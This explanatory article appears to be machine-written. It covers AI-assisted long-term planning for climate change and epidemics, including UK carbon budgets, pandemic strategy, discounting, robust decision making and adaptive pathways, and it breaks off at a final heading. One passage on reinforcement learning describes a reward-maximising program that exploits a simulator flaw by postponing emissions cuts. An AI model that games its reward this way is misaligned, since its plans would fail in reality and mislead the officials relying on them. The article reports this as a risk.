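# AI planning for climate change and epidemics over decades: evidence, risks of delegation and accountability

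## What a plan for decades contains, and what could be handed to AI

AI planning for climate change and epidemics is the use of artificial intelligence systems to help write, choose or carry out public plans whose effects reach decades ahead. A plan's planning horizon is the time between today and the last effects it takes into account, here usually 10 to 80 years. Governments wrote such plans long before anyone proposed using AI for part of the work. Officials run computer models, argue over the assumptions and submit a plan to ministers, who sometimes have to submit it to a parliament. Using AI raises the practical question of whether it could produce a plan that works, and the harder questions of how anyone would know in advance and who should answer for the result.

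### Two plans in force

The United Kingdom has plans for both climate change and epidemics. Its climate plan uses carbon budgets, each of which caps the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to set each budget 12 years before its period begins, according to the UK government's *Carbon Budgets* page. The budgets lead to a target for 2050, which since 2019 has been net zero, meaning that removals from the air must match any remaining emissions. The limits below are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (MtCO2e), a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale.

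| Budget | Period | Limit (MtCO2e) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | Met, 1% under the limit |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | Met, 14% under |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | Met, 15% under |
| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | Under way |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | In law |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | In law |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | In law since June 2026 |

The House of Commons approved the Seventh Carbon Budget on 24 June 2026 by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*. The budget allows about 107 MtCO2e a year, 87% below the 1990 level. The UK emitted roughly 407 MtCO2e in 2025.

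The law sets only the emissions limit. The measures for meeting the Fourth to Sixth budgets are in a separate document, the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan of October 2025, which relies mainly on electric vehicles, heat pumps and low-carbon electricity. As of July 2026, the government had not yet given Parliament the required delivery plan for the Seventh. In *Q&A*, a guide to the new budget, the journalist Evans (2026) reports the official estimate that existing measures would bring emissions to 84% below 1990 levels by 2040, a little short of the target. He also reports a required investment of about £880 billion over 25 years. The energy department runs the programme, and an independent statutory committee advises on each budget and reports to Parliament every year.

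The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, sets five goals and 15 outcomes for 2030. Most of the outcomes are capabilities: stockpiles of protective equipment, surveillance that laboratories can scale up, and response plans for each of five routes of transmission. Some have dates; for example, officials are to finish a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill", a ready-made set of emergency powers, by March 2027. The health department leads, with support from the Cabinet Office, and the government will review the strategy in 2028. The strategy has around £1 billion in funding for the current spending period, and later funding depends on later spending reviews. The government states that the strategy is not itself a plan for responding to a pandemic, but promises to prepare such plans as part of it.

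The pandemic strategy formally covers only four years, but much of what it pays for lasts longer. For example, a new biosecurity centre at Harlow should be fully operational by 2038, and the government wants to improve hospital ventilation and isolation space over the coming decades.

Planners can check a climate plan against results much more often than a pandemic plan. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so the total over many years matters more than any single year, and statisticians measure progress annually. If heat pumps sell badly, next year's figures show it, and ministers can try to make up the loss (at a cost) before the five years are out. Pandemic preparedness has no equivalent annual measure. The government counts six major pandemics in the UK since the start of the twentieth century, about one every two decades, so a bad assumption in a pandemic plan can go unnoticed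 for twenty years. In between, planners have only exercises and smaller outbreaks to learn from, and they can count masks in a warehouse without learning whether the masks will reach a care home in time. When a pandemic does come, it tests the plan within weeks. Scientists had an effective Covid-19 test by mid-January 2020, yet the public inquiry found that rising cases soon overwhelmed the capacity for testing and tracing, as LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports.

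### Forecast, scenario, plan and policy

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about AI planning comes from that.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so events can prove it wrong. Officials costed the Seventh Carbon Budget using the government's 2024 projections of gas prices, which were 75p a therm in 2025, falling to 70p by 2030. Evans notes that by June 2026 gas was trading at 115p after war in the Middle East.

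A scenario describes what could happen under stated assumptions, without predicting that it will. The officials' "high" price case, up to about 110p, was a scenario, and the market had already passed it. The official "reasonable worst case" for a respiratory pandemic, in which half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die, is also a scenario. That figure assumes nobody does anything to slow the disease, and a lower death toll in a real pandemic would not make it a failed prediction.

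A plan assigns actions to people, with money and dates. A policy is a standing rule or commitment, such as the zero-emission vehicle mandate, which obliges carmakers to sell a rising share of electric cars. Most plans include many policies. An AI system can write a fluent account of Britain in 2045 that is a scenario rather than a plan, because it assigns nobody to act and includes no budget. Naming a body to act may not be enough either. In November 2026 the ESNZ Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises energy and net-zero policy, concluded that organising the government's work around "missions" was failing to deliver across departments or to provide accountability.

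### Five tests of a workable plan

A workable plan is physically and technically feasible, affordable, lawful, politically durable and open to revision. The same standard applies whether a civil servant or an AI wrote it.

A plan is feasible if the equipment, people and physical processes can do what it requires by its deadline. Fitters put about 52,000 heat pumps into existing British homes in 2025, according to *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), the yearly report of the Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser. The government's aim implies around 250,000 a year by 2030, which would require growth of about 37% a year for five years. Installations grew by 56% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. The Committee thinks the pace is possible, citing other European markets. It is more worried about engineered removals, industrial processes that take carbon dioxide out of the air. These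 supply 17% of the planned cuts between 2031 and 2037, but the government has given little detail on how to build them.

The Committee also grades the whole programme. The UK has pledged internationally to cut emissions by 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. The Committee finds credible plans for 44% of the reductions still required, plans with some risks for another 15%, and no policy for 17%. This grading is probably the closest that current practice comes to testing whether a plan is workable, and anyone could apply it to a plan drafted by an AI system.

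Estimates of affordability depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The government puts the net investment cost of the transition at about 1.2% of GDP a year, while the Committee puts it at 0.2%. Evans gives two main reasons for the sixfold gap. The government counts less on changes in diet and flying, so it has to buy more removals, and it expects technology to get cheaper more slowly. Neither figure is a blunder, but a reader's idea of what the country can afford would be very different depending on which one they saw.

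A plan that passes the first two tests can still fail because it is unlawful. Campaigners won High Court challenges against two earlier climate delivery plans. In a pandemic, the problem is more often that ministers lack a legal power than that they have breached a duty. When Covid-19 arrived, they had a draft influenza bill ready, but its provisions proved insufficient.

Political durability is the hardest of the five to judge from a document. MPs passed the Climate Change Act in 2008 by 463 votes to five. By the 2026 vote on the Seventh Carbon Budget, which sets the limit for 2038–42, both the Conservatives and Reform UK had pledged to drop the 2050 goal. At least three general elections are due before that period ends. A government can also keep a target while weakening the measures meant to meet it. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 Budget the chancellor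 reaffirmed net zero but cut £1 billion from the programme for warmer homes and £700 million from hydrogen and carbon capture. Two weeks later, The Irish Times' *Cop out?* (2026) reported that ministers were preparing deep cuts to the rule that 80% of new cars sold in 2030 must be electric.

To meet the fifth test, a plan for decades has to be open to revision, because some of its assumptions will turn out false. Both British plans provide for this. The Climate Change Committee reports annually, the pandemic strategy is due for review in 2028, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page links to an online dashboard for tracking the inquiry's recommendations. But every review is also a chance to weaken the plan. The Committee warned in June that the year's review of the vehicle mandate must not lead to further concessions. An adaptive plan addresses this problem,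 at least partly, by stating in advance which observations will trigger which changes. Ministers who then loosen a target without the trigger have to defend a political choice and cannot present it as a response to new evidence.

### The models and the AI systems

Planners cannot try out thirty years of policy on a country, so they use simulators. For climate, they usually use an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate in one computer model to compare policies. In a simple version, each step covers a few years. The simulated economy produces goods and emissions, the emissions warm the simulated climate, and the warming damages the economy, which starts the next step a little poorer. The modeller changes a carbon tax or an investment rate, simulates the century again and compares the two runs. The climate part is much cruder than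 the models climate scientists use, so that society and climate can be simulated together.

Epidemic planners use compartmental models, which move people between groups. The classic one has three, susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), in a population of N:

- dS/dt = −βSI/N
- dI/dt = βSI/N − γI
- dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease when everyone around them is susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Their ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. If β is 0.5 a day and γ is 0.2 a day, people stay infectious for five days on average, the reproduction number is 2.5, and early cases double about every 2.3 days. At that rate, a testing service that can handle ten times today's cases would reach capacity in under eight days.

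The same arithmetic gives a planner a target. Non-pharmaceutical interventions, such as masking, testing or school closure, work by lowering β. In this example, halving β reduces the reproduction number to 1.25, so the epidemic still grows. It shrinks only if β falls by more than 60%.

In both cases a person proposes a measure and the simulator returns the consequences. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error, over thousands or millions of simulated runs, to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, explain how to use an integrated assessment model for this. The program reads the state of the simulated world, its actions alter quantities such as investment or the uptake of a technology, and some output of the model serves as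 the reward. The result is a "policy" in the technical sense, a rule that gives an action for every state the program may meet. Such a rule is closer to an adaptive plan than to a policy as a minister would use the word.

Such a search is attractive because it can cover combinations that no official would think to try and allow for consequences that arrive late. But somebody has to choose the reward, and as Rudd-Jones and colleagues stress, the answer can be no more valid than the simulator. If a model lets carbon removal grow at any speed at no extra cost, a program that maximizes reward will put off every difficult emissions cut and remove the carbon later. This is exploiting the model, which means scoring well by using an error or omission in the simulator, so that the plan would fail outside it. People can also rely on a convenient assumption, as the Committee's worry about removals suggests.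 Rudd-Jones and colleagues also observe that identifying the paths that lead to disaster may be easier than validating the best one. That would be a more modest use of the method, and perhaps a better one.

A world model is a simulator learned from data. For example, a program can learn from past records how people travel after a school closure, without anyone writing the equations, and then predict what follows from an action. World models can pick up detail that a hand-written model leaves out. They are weakest in situations unlike those in the records, and a plan for 2050 or for an unknown pathogen deals largely with such situations.

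The last tool is the large language model agent. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, including computer code. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop, so that it can search for documents, run a calculation and use the result in its next step. While a reinforcement learner inside a simulator handles only the quantities that the simulator contains, a language model agent can also read statutes, budgets and progress reports, run an integrated assessment model and write up the answer in prose. Proposals to delegate planning now tend to involve such agents because they can work with the documents and models that planners use.

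### Planning horizon and task horizon

The task horizon often mentioned in reports on AI progress is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It is easy to mistake for a planning horizon. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, maintains the best-known estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task horizon of "at least 16 hours" at a 50% success rate, but it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

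Sixteen hours, or two working days, measures how much work the system can complete, not how far into the future that work has effects. For example, the UK moved its 2050 target from 80% to net zero by changing one percentage in the Act, and this altered the course of policy for three decades. Conversely, a programmer can spend a week on software that nobody will need next year.

A deeper reason for caution is that nobody can check whether a thirty-year plan works soon after it is written. METR can measure a task horizon because its tasks, mostly in software, have results that someone can check soon after the work is done. An agent might spend 16 hours on a heating strategy and make no mistakes in the arithmetic or drafting, and the strategy could still fail because there were too few installers or a new government cancelled the grants. Three of the five tests (affordability, durability and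 openness to revision) depend largely on what people will do later.

Task horizons still matter, because drafting a plan consists mostly of tasks that take hours or days. The impact assessment for the Seventh Carbon Budget runs to 137 pages, with separate calculations for high and low fuel prices, fewer heat pumps and less carbon capture. The pandemic strategy calls for evidence reviews on every route of transmission and for departmental response plans with costs worked out in advance. An agent that could do such tasks reliably would let a small team examine many more options, or redo the whole analysis in the month when gas prices jump. But if a plan needs ten tasks, and each has an independent 50% chance of being done right, all ten will be right about once in a thousand attempts. Checking the work would therefore take up some of the time that agents save on drafting.

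### Five levels of delegation

A government can hand over a little or a lot of its planning to AI, so it helps to separate five levels of delegation. Most of the examples are illustrations, but the epidemic example for the "informing" level is a system in use.

| Level | What the AI system does | Climate example | Epidemic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Supplies facts, estimates or warnings | Flags that heat pump sales have fallen behind the planned path | Scans public sources for signs of new outbreaks |
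| Drafting | Writes text or options for people to rework | Produces a first version of a delivery plan's chapter on buildings | Adapts a respiratory response plan to a disease that insects carry |
| Recommending | Compares options and proposes one | Proposes a level for the next carbon budget | Advises which groups should get scarce tests first |
| Deciding | Makes a choice that takes effect without a person's approval | Sets next year's electric car quota within a range fixed by law | Closes and reopens schools as infection rates change |
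| Executing | Carries out measures directly | Adjusts charging times for millions of electric cars | Sends isolation notices and orders test kits |

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs an outbreak-scanning system that uses AI to help more than 110 countries spot new threats and respond faster. People still judge what a signal means and decide what to do about it.

The levels need not come in order. Software can carry out a measure that people decided on, with no AI in the planning. With Britain's Covid-19 contact-tracing app, for example, officials chose a rule and the app applied it to each user. The inquiry linked the app to a "pingdemic" that directly affected the economy. In one week about 4.5 million people, some 7% of UK adults, were isolating. When software applies a rule to so many people, officials have little time to notice that the rule is too broad.

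The law clearly separates recommending a carbon budget from setting one. A budget takes effect only after votes in both Houses of Parliament, so no AI system could set one unless Parliament first changed the Act. In practice, the distinction can be less clear. Ministers may reject the Climate Change Committee's advice on the level of a budget if they explain why, but no government has ever done so. An AI system whose recommendations ministers always accepted would have much the same influence over the target as the committee does, but Parliament could not summon it to explain its reasoning, as it can the committee's members.

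## Theory: choosing goals and acting when probabilities are unknown

An adviser who recommends a carbon budget, whether a committee or an AI system, has to decide how much people should give up now to protect people later. Scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, and the adviser can look up what a heat pump costs. But the decision also requires value judgments that data can't settle, such as how much a loss in 2126 should count against the same loss this year, or how many weeks of schooling to give up to save one life in an epidemic. When a program learns by maximizing a reward, whoever wrote the reward has already made these judgments, perhaps without noticing.

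### The Ramsey rule

Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting, which converts a future sum into the smaller sum today that they treat as equivalent. At a discount rate of r a year, a loss of L in T years has a present value of L/(1 + r)^T. The usual formula for the rate goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the discount rate on goods, in percent a year.
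- δ (delta) is the pure rate of time preference. It states how much less the planner counts people's welfare merely because they live later. At δ = 0, every generation counts the same.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption. It states how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. At η = 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich; at η = 2, a quarter as much.
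- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

δ gives people's welfare less weight because they live later, and ηg gives money less weight because the people who receive it will probably be richer. Only g is a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

The best-known dispute over these numbers began with the Stern Review, a study of climate economics that Nicholas Stern led for the UK government in 2006. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, reports its inputs as δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the same figure as Stern's preferred rate. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the return on capital. In his simplest illustration, capital returns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, so a planner with η = 1 needs a δ of 3%. Writers on the dispute usually put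 the rate in his models of that period at about 5.5%.

Over a century, small differences in the rate compound into enormous ones:

| Discount rate | Value today of a $1 trillion loss in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1.4% (Stern) | $249 billion |
| 5% (Nordhaus's illustration) | $7.6 billion |
| 5.5% (usual figure for Nordhaus's models) | $4.7 billion |

A planner who uses Stern's discount rate would pay up to 53 times as much today to prevent the same loss as one who uses 5.5%, even if the two agree on every fact about the climate.

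Nordhaus tested how much of the disagreement came from δ alone. He used DICE, his integrated assessment model, to calculate the carbon price that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. With δ starting at 3%, the best price for 2005 was $17.12 per ton of carbon. When he changed only δ, to 0.1%, the price rose to $159. He then kept δ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the simulated economy again matched observed returns and savings, and the price fell to $19.55. A planner can therefore treat all generations equally and still recommend a low initial carbon price, if she also thinks that future people will be richer and that extra money will do little for them.

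### Which rate is right

Stern argues on ethical grounds that people should not count for less because they are born later. His 0.1% rate reflects only the small chance that humanity will no longer exist.

Nordhaus replies that the Review's assumptions have absurd consequences. If scientists found a quirk of the climate that would cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards, those assumptions would justify paying about $7 trillion today, some 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it. He also points out that people today would be making sacrifices for descendants ten times as rich. The Review has consumption per person growing from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, and to about $81,000 even in its high-damage case.

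A defender of Stern might answer that the people who matter most are the descendants who will be poor even if the average one is rich. Severe warming could also slow the growth that is supposed to make the rest rich. The market argument is that money invested at 5% would do more for people in 2126 than cutting emissions. That requires somebody to invest the money and leave the proceeds alone for a century, which may never happen.

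Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, took neither side. He was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but stressed that economists know much less about the right rate than they tend to think. This uncertainty lowers the effective discount rate below the average of the possible rates. Suppose a planner thinks 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be the true return over the century. The expected present value of the $1 trillion loss is the average of $249 billion and $4.7 billion, or about $127 billion. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same value. That rate is well below the midpoint of 3.45% because the low-rate case contributes almost all of the expected value. Averaging in this way makes sense if the rate is an unknown fact about future returns, but it is harder to justify if the two rates express different moral views.

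Some economists try to base δ and η on evidence instead of the analyst's judgement. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest accept that disagreement over the two values remains, and fit both to evidence on interest rates and uncertain growth. This makes climate policy consistent with other public investment. But interest rates reflect bargains among people alive today. Economists can use them to show that a pair of values for δ and η does not fit the way people save, but not that people save enough for their descendants. *How should we value future*, an article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise treats the discount rate as an ethical judgement that determines the result.

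A government can also avoid the calculation. Nordhaus argues that if the aim is to prevent dangerous warming, it is more transparent to limit warming directly than to pick a low discount rate to reach the same policy. The Climate Change Act does roughly this for emissions. Officials under it do not have to choose δ before they compare heat pumps with hydrogen, although Parliament made a judgement about future people when it chose the limit.

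### Deaths, schooling, liberty and income

Discounting matters less in a plan for epidemics. A £1 billion loss in a pandemic 20 years away is worth £757 million today at 1.4% and £343 million at 5.5%, a ratio of about two instead of 53. The harder problem is to compare different kinds of harm. A planner might try to minimize a total such as

H = aD + bS + cL + Y

where D is the number of deaths, S the days of schooling lost, L the days that people spend under restrictions, and Y the income lost in pounds. The weights a, b and c convert the other harms into pounds.

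A hypothetical school closure keeps three million pupils at home for 20 school days and prevents 2,000 deaths. Leaving aside liberty and income, pupils lose 60 million days of school, or 30,000 for each death prevented. A planner willing to give up at most 20,000 pupil-days to prevent a death would keep the schools open, while one willing to give up 40,000 would close them, even if both used the same compartmental model with the same values of β and γ.

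Choosing a unit of harm also requires a value judgement. The closure saves 20,000 years of life if the people it saves would have lived another 10 years on average, and 80,000 if they are younger and would have lived another 40. A planner who counts deaths would weigh these cases equally, while one who counts years of life would give the second four times the weight. A single total also doesn't show that the pupils who lose schooling are mostly not the people whose lives the closure saves.

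Economists can estimate some weights from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs or the earnings that pupils lose when they miss school, but liberty has no comparable price. A government may prefer to limit restrictions on liberty, for example by allowing no closure longer than four weeks without a vote, but someone still has to choose that limit. A planner may also refuse to add up different harms and benefits at all. Nordhaus mentions a precautionary rule under which society makes the worst possible outcome as bearable as it can, which might mean stockpiling vaccines, grain and oil against plagues and famines.

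Planners can use software to postpone the choice of weights. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) had a program search for policies that no alternative beats on both temperature and economic output. Picking one of those policies still requires stating preferences.

### Deep uncertainty

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, a planner would have to act without knowing how fast carbon removal can grow or how the next pathogen will spread. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the research organisation RAND, call this deep uncertainty, which they define as a situation where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The dispute over δ is therefore a case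 of deep uncertainty as well as an ethical disagreement. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* widens the definition to include disagreement over the boundaries of the system under study.

The standard response is to use subjective probabilities. The analyst asks experts how likely each future is, weights each outcome by its probability and picks the plan with the best expected result. A serious argument for this is that anyone who buys a small stockpile is already acting as if a severe pandemic were unlikely, so it seems better to state the number openly. Lempert and colleagues object that such numbers represent knowledge poorly when dozens of uncertain quantities depend on one another. A group that cannot agree on them may never reach a decision, and a plan fitted closely to a best guess may fail if the guess is wrong. Lempert and colleagues still see a use for probabilities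 late in an analysis, when only a few uncertainties matter, provided the analyst asks how much the probabilities would have to change to alter the conclusion.

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for protective equipment. Under plan A, it buys a small stockpile. Under plan B, it buys a medium one and signs contracts for emergency production. Under plan C, it buys enough for the worst case. The table gives each plan's total cost in billions of pounds, including the harm the plan fails to prevent.

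| Plan | Mild future | Middle future | Severe future | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best available plan for that future. The lowest costs in the mild, middle and severe futures are 2, 4 and 10. Plan A has no regret in the first two, but it costs 30 in the severe future, so its regret there is 20. Plan B's regrets are 3, 2 and 2, and plan C's are 8, 6 and 0. A planner who minimizes the maximum regret chooses B, while one who minimizes the worst possible cost chooses C.

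Now suppose that the experts agree on a 50% chance of the mild future but not on the rest. If the severe future has probability s, the middle one has 0.5 − s, and the expected costs are:

- Plan A: 0.5 × 2 + (0.5 − s) × 4 + 30s = 3 + 26s
- Plan B: 0.5 × 5 + (0.5 − s) × 6 + 12s = 5.5 + 6s
- Plan C: 10

Plan A is cheapest when s is below 12.5%, and plan B is cheapest above that. Plan C is never cheapest, because s cannot exceed 50%. The experts therefore don't need to agree on whether the chance of a severe pandemic is 20% or 40%. They only need to decide whether it is above or below 12.5%, which may still be hard.

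The statistician L. J. Savage proposed the rule of minimizing the maximum regret and knew its faults. Lempert and colleagues note that the rule can give a remote disaster too much influence. They add that in a group it gives a view the same weight whether one member or twenty hold it, so participants can sway the result by misstating their beliefs. They still measure regret, but they look for plans with small regret across many futures and several sets of values, and they report the futures in which a plan does badly.

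### Robust decision making

Their method, robust decision making, looks for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is the best in none. It has roughly these steps:

1. The analysts and the parties to the decision list the actions available, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships between them.
2. A simulator combines these into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one possible future with one plan. The analysts lean towards including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more damage.
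3. The computer calculates each plan's regret in each future, separately for each measure of success, and the analysts pick a promising candidate.
4. The computer then searches for futures in which the candidate fails, and the analysts work out what those futures have in common.
5. The analysts change the plan to guard against these failures, see what the protection costs, and repeat the search.
6. The decision makers see which failures remain and judge whether to accept the risk.

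Lempert and others summarized the central loop in 2006 in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. Planners propose a plan, find the clusters of futures in which it fails, and weigh the tradeoffs of hedging against them.

The 2003 book demonstrates the method on sustainable development over a century, using a simple model of a rich North and a poorer South. The RAND team began with 16 fixed strategies, which sped up the fall in pollution per unit of output by zero, one, two or four percentage points a year in each region. "Slight Speed-Up" added one point in both. Judged by human development in the North, it had little regret in almost every future. Judged by a worldwide measure that included the environment, it failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. "Crash Effort" performed adequately in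 those futures but wasted money in the easier ones. Each of the 16 strategies failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures.

The team therefore tried plans that adjust. One set a milestone for pollution and let policy change each year to reach it. It looked robust until the team had the computer search from 500 random starting points for futures in which it did badly. In the worst future it found, cutting pollution faster in the South cost about ten times what experience suggested. The final strategy kept the milestones but let governments relax them if costs rose too far. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005), an article on the same work, calls such a mechanism a "safety valve", which ensures that emissions fall without becoming too expensive to cut.

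The exercise shows that the method can expose weaknesses that a handful of scenarios would miss. It is much weaker evidence about what governments should do, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, because the model was simple and RAND staff stood in for the interested parties. More runs would not correct an error that all the scenarios share, such as assuming that carbon removal can grow at any speed.

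### Adaptive pathways

*Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the adaptive plan. The planner chooses x, the "here-and-now" decision, before learning the uncertain quantity z. She also chooses a function y(z), which sets what she will do later for each possible value of z. A simple choice is a straight-line rule, y(z) = Uz + v, under which the later action changes in proportion to z. A trigger is a cruder rule, under which she does nothing until z passes a threshold and then builds.

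Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed a widely cited form of such planning in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. The planner sets out a vision of the future, commits to short-term actions and prepares a framework to guide later ones. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain that every action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its objectives. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, showing where they can switch from one to another, and choose signals to monitor so that they know when a switch is coming.

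London's flood plan works this way. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it with partners in 2012 to cover the Thames estuary to the end of the century and beyond. *Thames Estuary 2100* (Environment Agency, 2021) describes a set of pathways and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. The agency expects the Thames Barrier to stop giving enough protection in about 2070. The four options after that are improving the barrier, adding flood storage, building a new barrier, or building one with locks.

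According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the trigger for raising the defences downstream of the barrier is based on the water level at Southend that the tide has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in any year. The work is due when that level passes 5.24 metres above the national reference height. The Environment Agency (2021) monitors ten indicators. Most are physical, such as sea level, river flows and the condition of the defences, but one is the attitude of the public and institutions to flood risk.

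The first full review made some use of the plan's openness to revision. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the review brought the deadline for adapting the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040. It kept all the barrier options open. This is decent evidence that planners will change dates in response to monitoring, but they have yet to make the expensive choice of a barrier option. The Environment Agency also cannot carry out the whole plan alone. Its *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk* puts the agency's own share at 12% of more than 3,000 defences.

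A trigger has to allow for the time the response takes. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a timetable with a barrier decision by 2040 and a working solution by 2070, 30 years later. If the sea rose 8 millimetres a year, it would rise 24 centimetres in that time, so the trigger would have to be at least that far below the level at which the present barrier fails.

In an epidemic the margin is even larger relative to capacity. With the transmission and recovery rates used earlier (β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 a day), early infections grow about 67-fold in two weeks. If a measure takes two weeks to relieve hospitals, ministers have to order it when patients fill only about 1.5% of the beds set aside for the disease. A trigger that early will sometimes go off for an outbreak that would have died out, and how many false alarms to accept again depends on the weights chosen.

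### Why a later government may abandon the plan

Lempert and colleagues stress that the people who live in the future will shape it, so today's planners can only influence the options those people have. A later government may drop a plan because it has learned something or because voters have changed their minds. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* showed that a government may drop a plan even if neither has happened. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises because a plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best once others have acted on it.

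In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once houses are there, however, protecting them is the better choice. Builders know this in advance, so they build anyway and the government pays for the defences.

Governments face the same temptation in climate policy. Suppose a steelmaker can build a cleaner furnace for an extra £500 million. It will save £600 million in carbon charges if the government keeps its announced carbon price, but only £200 million if the government cuts the price. If q is the chance that the price survives, the furnace pays for itself when 600q + 200(1 − q) is at least 500, so q must be at least 75%. Ministers want the firm to believe in the price so that it invests, but once the furnace is built, they can cut the price to please voters and the country will still have the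 furnace. A firm that expects this will not build it. Vaccine makers face a similar risk if a government promises a generous price to firms that prepare for a pandemic, because the government will want to bargain for a lower one once the vaccine exists.

The standard remedy is to hand the decision to an independent body, as many countries have done with interest rates. Officials with a fixed mandate and long terms have no election to win, so they gain little by cutting the carbon price after the furnace is built. If their independence raises the firm's estimate of q from 60% to 80%, the firm's expected saving rises from £440 million to £520 million, and it builds the furnace. The same reasoning would support an independent health body that activates pandemic measures when a trigger is reached, without waiting for a minister who fears bad publicity.

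Delegating these decisions to an independent body reduces voters' control over them. A carbon price or a school closure takes from some people to benefit others, and the level the body sets depends on δ, η and the other weights, about which voters disagree. An official bound by the old mandate would struggle to tell whether the government was breaking its promise or the voters had changed their minds. Independence also protects bad plans as much as good ones. The protection is never complete, because a parliament that can create such a body can also abolish it. All of this would apply equally to an AI system with the power to set the carbon price.

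A partial answer is for elected politicians to choose the goal and the trigger, and for an independent body to certify whether events have reached the trigger. The steelmaker then knows under what conditions the price will fall and can estimate how likely they are. Voters can still change the rule, but they have to do it openly. This arrangement only helps with contingencies that somebody anticipated.

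### Language models in planning under deep uncertainty

Much of the labour in these methods comes at the beginning, when analysts turn people's descriptions of a problem into equations and code. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave part of that work to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant. They asked it to identify the components of a model from a plain description, add the perspectives of two interested parties, combine them and write a program ready for standard robust decision software. The test problems were a lake that pollution can damage irreversibly and a wind-power producer bidding in an electricity market.

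The system needed help to do this. In the lake problem that Pei and colleagues describe in detail, it first treated the pollution threshold as a constant, and its code contained three errors, including a search that missed the correct threshold. In the electricity problem, it mishandled bids at the market price. At the first step, it needed an average of fewer than one correction when given a full description of the problem and 4.5 when given a short one. The researchers could spot the errors because they had a reference version of each problem, which a team modelling a real estuary or epidemic would not have. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which probably make fewer coding mistakes.

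The description of the lake problem gave an equation for benefits and a condition for failure, from which the system inferred that the objective was to maximize expected discounted benefits while avoiding failure. That is a reasonable guess, but people who live by a real lake might accept a small risk of failure in return for more income. In the electricity problem, the system suggested that some quantities might shift in the long run. Pei and colleagues counted this as an error because their reference version held those quantities constant, but a real planning team might have wanted the suggestion. Pei and colleagues recommend using language models as decision aids, not as stand-alone planners.

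### What a wider search can settle

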